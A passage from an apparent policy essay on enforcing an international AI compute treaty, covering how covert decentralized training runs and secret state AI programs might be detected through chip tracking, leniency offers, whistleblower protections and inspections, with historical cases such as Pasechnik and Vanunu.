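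A nervous owner can also just disconnect. Machines left the Pluralis-8B run 607 times in 40 days, and the training continued. Leaving does not cancel the penalty for past participation, but for an owner who doubts inspectors will ever trace the machine, it is much easier than hiring a lawyer and confessing. A treaty could make confession nearly as easy by letting small owners report online and keep their machines if they report promptly.

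The 190 deceived owners have nothing to confess, but they may be more likely than the ten to expose the run. If each had a one in a thousand chance of becoming suspicious and telling inspectors, the chance of at least one tip would be 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for a report from the ten. The deceived owners probably know that their machines are training an AI model, but not that the run is illegal. A public register of approved runs would let them check. Once it existed, an owner who lent a server to an unlisted run would find it hard to claim ignorance, and so might have a reason to seek leniency.

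### What a contributor could prove

An owner in a DiLoCo-style pool could give inspectors a complete copy of the unfinished model, which would be better evidence than most chip dealers could offer. If the pool instead divides the model among owners, each could give only a few layers, the software and the addresses it contacted. *Agora*, the report on Pluralis-8B (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), presents this division as an advantage because it keeps the model's value within the network that trained it, and cites work on preventing anyone from extracting the full model from the machines. In a secret run, the same design would leave each informant with less evidence to offer.

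One confession would rarely stop the training. Lidin and colleagues kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so a spare could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at once.

The people who coordinate a pool know much more than its contributors. In the Pluralis-8B run, one service admitted every machine and assigned it to part of the model, and Pluralis Research operated the services that monitored the training and saved its progress. Covenant-72B used a validator, a program that scored the contributions and chose which to include. If someone other than the organizer operates such a service for a secret run, that operator is the best target for a leniency offer, much as Khan's middleman in Dubai would have been. If the organizer operates it, nobody else may be able to prove the whole scheme.

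### Which owners would be in breach

The table applies the draft treaty's line of 16 H100-equivalents to the contributors' machines.

| Contributor's equipment | H100-equivalents | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| one consumer graphics card, as in much of Pluralis-8B | well under 1 | no |
| a server with eight H100s, as in INTELLECT-1 | 8 | no |
| a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, the expected minimum for Covenant-72B | about 18 | yes |

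A typical contributor to Covenant-72B would have broken the treaty just by keeping the server in an unmonitored building. The 200 owners in the example would not, because each has only eight H100s. Unless national law also punished people for knowingly helping with an unapproved run, even the ten who know would have nothing to confess, and only the organizer would. A treaty that relies on leniency should therefore make knowing participation an offense, however small the machine.

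Lowering the threshold would put more owners in breach. But it would also make tracking harder and more intrusive, Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

Rahman would keep the threshold at 16 H100s but apply it to the chips' memory as well as their speed, because a site with more memory can train a larger model. He estimates that this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites would need more staff, who might reveal the run.

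### Does it defeat a treaty?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to fail before other parts of enforcement as limits are lowered. Training over slow connections makes the search harder, because a forbidden run no longer needs any building large enough to notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade if these training methods keep improving. Barnett expects the methods' spread to be difficult to reverse.

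Distributed training methods also weaken some technical safeguards. Scher and Thiergart favored slowing the connections between groups of chips. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Al Ramiah and colleagues consider network restrictions increasingly questionable, because training now needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic but concedes that a competent violator might evade them. Rahman thinks this monitoring would have very little effect.

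The more hopeful argument is that inspectors can follow the chips wherever the owners put them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will keep working at any cluster size, because so few factories make them. Spreading a run out also wastes compute, so a violator needs more chips. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as for a centralized one. He concludes that chip registries, together with whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work, could make it possible to monitor distributed training again. Without these measures, he thinks, such training could get past every existing or proposed limit.

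Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects will catch up with the leading companies this decade, because they are unlikely to gather enough chips. It estimates how large they could become from Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is a fiftieth of the limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose but twenty times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Decentralized training is therefore an immediate problem for a treaty that bans runs of 10^24 FLOP, but a distant one for a treaty that restricts only the largest models.

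Under the stricter treaty, tracking new chips would not be enough at first, because many existing chips have no known owner and the smallest illegal run needs only a few hundred chips. One operator with a few dozen servers at separate addresses would be very hard to find, and would have no partners who might report the breach.

Consumer graphics cards are another gap, since Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis and a registry of AI chips might omit them too. A pool of these cards training at the pace of Pluralis-8B would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Finishing in three months would require about 17 times as many contributors, or more than 5,000. An organizer could hardly recruit that many people without advertising, which would give inspectors a chance to sign up.

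## State programs that own every part of the supply chain

A government that controls its own chip makers, power grid and laboratories may need no outside help to break an AI treaty in secret, whereas a smuggler needs dealers and a pool organizer needs computer owners. Scher and colleagues name two threats that could make their treaty fail: covert state projects inside member countries, and countries that never join.

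### Why the count falls to one

In the counting example, the program office, laboratory, finance ministry and chip company behind the state's secret cluster count as one party, because the same leaders would decide whether any of them confessed. A chip company director who wanted to hand over invoices in exchange for immunity would need permission from the government that ordered the breach. This is true even if the state doesn't own the company, as long as officials can order it to supply the chips and say nothing.

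An individual in the program can act without permission but would gain little from immunity. The government that could prosecute the individual wants the breach to succeed, so the penalty *F* in the reporting model is zero. The formula then gives a threshold of 100 percent, which means that staying silent is the better choice however likely a colleague is to report, and the distrust that breaks up cartels has no effect.

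Individuals in the program mainly fear punishment for talking. An engineer who goes to the police, a ministry or an official hotline at home is reporting the breach to the government that committed it. An engineer who goes to inspectors abroad cannot safely return, and the government can still punish relatives. If the engineer values silence at 10 and exile at −50, an offer has to be worth more than 60 to change the decision.

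A whistleblower in a secret state program could be arrested before any inspector heard of the breach, because people often report internally first. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that half had first told someone inside their own organization.

Some governments are divided. A navy or a rival ministry may gain by embarrassing the program office, and an independent parliament or court can expose what the office is doing. Outsiders can seldom judge such rivalries in advance, so a treaty designer should assume that the state acts as a single decision-maker.

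### Where China's chips come from

China comes closest to owning the whole supply chain. Aqib Zakaria's 2026 estimate for ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips that Chinese organizations can use.

| Source | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
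| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Estimates of smuggled chips are especially unstable. News of the Super Micro case alone raised Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips. The table leaves out Nvidia's H200 chips because Chinese orders for them were still unconfirmed. Large deliveries of H200s would raise the imported share considerably.

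A companion ChinaTalk article by Nick Corvino reached 2.8 million by a different method. Corvino estimated that China's AI services and training runs require at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that about 20 percent of the country's chips are busy at any moment. The same method would give 5.6 million if the share were 10 percent and 1.9 million if it were 30 percent, so the close match between the two totals is partly luck. Still, both suggest that China has access to roughly an eighth of the world's AI computing power.

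Chinese companies made about half of the chips in China, and Huawei made more than three-quarters of that half. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 1 percent of the Chinese-made stock. A careful program would choose these chips because no foreign seller has a record of them. It would avoid smuggled chips, because the brokers could reveal the program, and rented ones, because a foreign cloud company would have the billing records.

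China still depends on foreign companies to make more chips. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and export controls have kept them out of China, so Chinese factories use older foreign machines. They also need high-bandwidth memory, for which Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Chinese firms are developing their own version. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

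These shortages would limit a secret program's growth but not stop it from starting, because a government that diverted finished chips would need no more memory or machines until it wanted to expand.

### What the United States could order its companies to do

The American supply chain is private and partly foreign. The table compares it with China's.

| Input | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
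| Chip design | Huawei, Alibaba and others | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others |
| Chip manufacture | Chinese factories with foreign machines | mostly TSMC in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | imports, with domestic production starting | two South Korean firms and Micron |
| Electricity | state-owned grid companies | mostly private utilities |
| AI developers | mostly private companies | mostly private companies |

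The United States would depend even more than China on foreign factories for new chips, but American companies already own most of the world's AI chips. An American program would need to take over some of these chips, with the companies' help and silence, and would not need to buy many more.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, describes growing calls for government involvement in AI development, including a congressional commission's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence. Such a program would break no treaty now, but if a treaty took effect later, the government would already have a laboratory and a staff used to working in secret.

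Several laws could help the US government enlist companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, presidents have required firms to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Congress wrote the act with factories in mind, and it is unclear how far the act could force a developer to train a model. The act also does not impose secrecy, so the government would need other laws for that.

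The strongest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Scher and colleagues explain that this law makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private company. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to publish, or even use, what they have tried to patent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for sensitive AI research done outside government. It would aim to keep dangerous methods from spreading, but the same power could hide a forbidden project.

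The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may classify privately created information in this way. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before the Court could rule.

More recently, American surveillance law has forced companies to cooperate in silence. In 2007 the government ordered Yahoo to hand over foreign users' communications. Yahoo objected before a secret court, lost, and complied after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public learned of the wider program, PRISM, only in 2013, from Edward Snowden, who worked for a government contractor. The court released the main papers on Yahoo's challenge the following year. Yahoo had the motive and the evidence to expose the program, but it kept quiet for years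 because the law required it to.

An American company that received such an order under an AI treaty would count as one party with its government. The company could fight the order in court, which a Chinese company could hardly do, and some members of Congress would probably know of the spending. But neither the company's staff nor those members could lawfully tell foreign inspectors. American law lets intelligence staff take complaints to an inspector general or to congressional committees, but not to an international body. Each treaty member would have to write an exception into its secrecy laws. Without one, an American engineer who reported a classified training run would be committing a crime, as a Chinese engineer would.

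### Suppliers beyond the state's reach

A foreign company that sells memory or maintains machines does not answer to the offending government, so it remains a separate party, but it normally won't know that it is supplying a breach. For example, SK Hynix might know how many memory stacks a Chinese chip company bought without knowing that some of the finished chips went to an army base.

The memory supplier's records are still useful. If a country bought enough memory for 500,000 chips and declared 450,000, inspectors could ask about the other 50,000. They would have to allow for defective chips, and the chip company could blame a bad production run, so inspectors should see the scrap. The comparison would work less well as Chinese companies learned to make their own memory.

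A foreign supplier that helped to hide deliveries, for example by selling machines off the books, would have something to confess. Its home government could offer it leniency, and the state breaking the treaty could not silence the supplier's directors. ASML, Samsung and TSMC have large legal businesses to protect, so leniency would be valuable to them. To avoid this risk, a program could rely on its existing stock.

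Scher and colleagues expect even classified programs to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They are probably right about most chips, but a sale record shows only the first owner, and a government can requisition chips afterward. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI figures that attribute 1.12 million chips to China without naming a company.

### Thousands of people would know

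The main objection is that a government project employs many people, any of whom could talk. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A large AI project would need far fewer. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to progress. Technicians, guards and officials would bring the project's total into the thousands, but many of them would not know the work was forbidden.

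Past programs give a rough idea of how often such people talk. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program after the convention banning them took effect in 1975, and the first senior insider to describe it to the West did so in 1989. If 3,000 people understood the program's purpose, that is one report per 43,500 person-years or so. At Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, at least three people passed secrets to the Soviet Union between 1943 and 1945. If the laboratory had 3,000 staff for two and a half years, that is at least one report per 2,500 person-years. The staff numbers are guesses, and the table shows how much the result depends on which record applies.

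| Rate taken from | Chance that at least one of 1,000 informed staff reports in three months | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program | 0.6% | 11% |
| Los Alamos | 10% | 86% |

Neither rate is high enough to rely on for a three-month training run. But a state would probably build up a program over years, and over five years the Los Alamos rate would make exposure likely. The Los Alamos spies sympathized with the government they were helping and lived in a fairly open country, so their record may overstate the chance of exposure in a closed one. However, researchers who feared superintelligence might have an equally strong motive, and could see reporting as a way to protect their own country too.

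States take precautions to stop insiders from exposing secret programs. At Los Alamos, officials separated the working groups, monitored all contact with the outside world and housed families on the site. After Edward Snowden's leaks, according to AI Frontiers, the US National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive decisions and watched staff for unusual behavior. The policy researcher Dean Ball doubts that top engineers would accept such restrictions, because they could join a startup instead. His argument would be weaker under a treaty that shut down research at the leading AI companies, since a secret program might then be the only place to do the work.

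The scientists' absence could be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors interview people who used to do restricted research and monitor their employment. Scher and Thiergart favor a similar check on the hundreds to thousands of experts able to contribute to leading AI or chip work. If fifty of a country's best researchers gave up public work in the same year, inspectors would know whom to ask about. A government could try to avoid this by giving its researchers cover jobs or by training younger people whom inspectors weren't monitoring.

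The number of people needed may also fall as AI systems take over engineering, and a smaller group would be easier to vet.

### Insiders who exposed secret weapons work

A few people have revealed secret state weapons programs at great personal risk.

| Person | Position | What the person revealed | How late | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu, 1986 | technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site | photographs and details of an underground plutonium plant | over 20 years after the reactor started | Israeli agents abducted him from Rome; 18 years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement |
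| Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989 | director of a Soviet biological institute | the scale of the weapons program, including work on drug-resistant plague | 14 years after the ban took effect | exile in Britain |
| Ken Alibek, 1992 | second in command of Biopreparat, the program's civilian front | the program's organization, factories and weapons | 17 years after the ban took effect | a new life in the United States |
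| Hussein Kamel, 1995 | Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programs | details of banned weapons work | four years after Iraq accepted inspections | killed days after returning home with a promise of pardon |

Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the program Vanunu exposed did not breach it. Western governments had long believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, and Vanunu provided evidence of how many. Israel imprisoned him for the disclosure, even though he had made it to a newspaper in London.

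Pasechnik revealed more that was new than Alibek, who confirmed and extended his account when the program was already in decline. Western analysts had suspected the Soviet program, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and the biological weapons convention gave nobody a right to inspect. Pasechnik contacted the British while on a business trip to France. This one well-placed informant persuaded Britain and the United States, which pressed the Soviet leadership in private and won visits to four sites in early 1991, where their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted to the program in 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik came forward and after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

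Hussein Kamel's case is the closest to a confession by someone in charge. After he fled to Jordan, Iraq gave inspectors a large store of documents and admitted to having filled weapons with biological agents, apparently because it feared he would reveal these things anyway. He was killed after returning to Iraq on a promise of pardon, which gives other officials reason to distrust such a promise from a government they have exposed.

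None of these people acted for immunity, and all reported late. Other informants may have come forward early and stayed secret, so the list probably makes insiders look slower to report than they are. Opportunity also mattered, since three of the four held senior posts and all four spoke after leaving the country. A government can prevent such departures by refusing to let key staff travel.

The 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected are milder, since most happened in the United States, but 43 percent involved government bodies. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Between 57 and 67 percent faced retaliation, and four people received death threats. At least 87 percent had partly moral motives, and 27 percent were partly motivated by money, although rewards were seldom available. All 30 reported successfully and became well known,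 so we cannot tell from this sample how many others gave up.

### What the draft treaty offers insiders

Part of Article X in the draft by Scher and colleagues protects informants, because the nuclear treaty does not protect them from their own governments. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith report a breach or a planned breach, along with their family members and close associates. A version published on the website If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same text.

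Member states would have to prevent retaliation against informants, including dismissal, criminal charges and imprisonment. They would also offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and safe passage, and set up anonymous reporting channels. Punishing an informant would be a separate breach of the treaty.

The asylum offer has good precedents. A 1949 American law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists. Either number would be generous for a program with a thousand informed staff. Scher and colleagues make cash rewards optional because governments might object to paying citizens to defect. Beri and Baker recommend giving informants on companies a share of the fine, but that would not work against a state that pays no fine. The treaty organization would have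 to pay rewards from its own budget, and a scientist who gives up a career and a country could reasonably expect a lifetime income.

The draft would weaken this protection by giving the United States and China everything the treaty's technical body receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's tip about a Chinese project would automatically go to Beijing. Another clause protects informants' identities, but a report with the name removed could still identify the informant if only twenty people knew the facts in it. The sharing rule needs an exception for reports that accuse either government.

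Interviews are similarly weak because the draft would let a researcher's home government oversee them to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal a state secret in front of an official. The domestic reporting channels that each member must set up would also be useless if that member were the one breaking the treaty.

The asylum rules could shut out the best witnesses. Scher and colleagues suggest using the 1951 Refugee Convention as a framework for asylum, but also suggest that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The convention denies refugee status to people suspected of such crimes, so the head of a secret laboratory could be ineligible. A written promise of immunity and asylum, binding on every member, would remove this obstacle. It would also give state employees a reason to come forward, since they would otherwise face prosecution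 abroad, or at home if the government fell.

### Protecting people from their own government

Baker and colleagues propose routine visits to an inspectors' building, which would let an informant make contact unnoticed. All visits should last the same amount of time, since a longer one would reveal who had talked. Large firms could send only their most relevant staff. Inspectors would check the list of these staff against publications and social media, and test whether visitors knew what people in their jobs should know. If the government sent impostors, any of them could report the deception.

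The program that Baker and colleagues propose could protect someone at a declared laboratory who noticed false records. It would do much less for the staff of a secret site, because the government would leave them off the list. Some of them may still join the visits because they hold cover jobs at declared organizations, and colleagues could mention people who had disappeared. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the program needs the inspected government's cooperation, and that enough loyalty and division of labor could defeat it.

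A treaty could give researchers with relevant skills the right to travel abroad with their families, for example to one approved conference a year. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet bioweapons scientist, defected during a single trip abroad. A country that stopped its leading AI scientists from traveling would attract suspicion.

Scher suggests that intelligence agencies question public officials who are likely to know about secret projects, and perhaps test them with improved lie detectors if researchers can develop any. A government that allowed this would be unusually committed to the treaty. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing such detectors because governments could abuse them.

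### Would anyone find a large project?

Scher and colleagues believe that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. A secret program has to get its chips from a traceable supply chain, power them and staff them, and outsiders can look for signs of each. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for checking other countries at every cluster size, but only somewhat useful for a country searching its own territory. They are confident partly because they expect governments to sign such a treaty only if fear of AI is widespread, which would make more insiders willing to talk.

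Arms control gives this view some support. National intelligence agencies helped expose undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, and Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from governments rather than through its own inspections. The Soviet Union had sources inside the Manhattan Project long before the first test, despite the project's guards and censors.

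Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden government site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. A state can refuse overflights and order the grid company to withhold its records, which leaves satellites and informants as ways to find the site. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may be unable to see inside rivals' military sites. The draft treaty would also allow lighter monitoring of sensitive military data centers.

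A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at half speed, would pass the draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. It would take about eight months to reach the limit of 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose. So even if intelligence agencies found the program within a year, it could already have finished its first forbidden model. Detection would still matter, because the government would want to train and use better models, and other countries could then respond.

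The disagreement is partly about project size. A project with 100,000 chips, thousands of staff and several years of construction would probably leak to some foreign intelligence service, though perhaps not in time. A project with 260 chips and a few dozen loyal engineers on a military base, which is also a serious breach under a strict treaty, could probably stay hidden for as long as its government wanted.

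Intelligence reports can also describe programs that do not exist. Scher compares the search for secret AI projects with earlier searches for secret weapons and cites the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on Iraq, which found reason to doubt many of the human sources behind Britain's case for war. One source for the American case, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany known as Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Offers of asylum and rewards would attract false reports like his, so an informant should receive safety at once but the full reward only after inspectors have confirmed the report.

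Confirming a breach requires access. Under the draft, the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. Its officials could erase a model in that time, but they could hardly remove 10,000 chips while other countries watched the roads. The decision needs consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The version on If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority, but either country could still block an inspection until the council had more than two members. Baker and colleagues point to a remedy from nuclear inspections, where other states can presume that a country refusing to cooperate has something to hide.

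### When the government changes

A state can also confess, and a new government may have good reason to. Yeltsin admitted to a program that his Soviet predecessors had denied. In 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and since dismantled them. Libya confessed without a change of ruler, but it was under sanctions and had just had a cargo of centrifuges seized.

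A treaty could encourage such disclosures by promising that a new government would face no sanctions for a predecessor's secret program if it reported the program within, say, six months of taking office. The government would also have to admit inspectors and surrender the chips and every copy of the model. The program's staff might be the only people who know where all the copies are, so the promise should cover them too.
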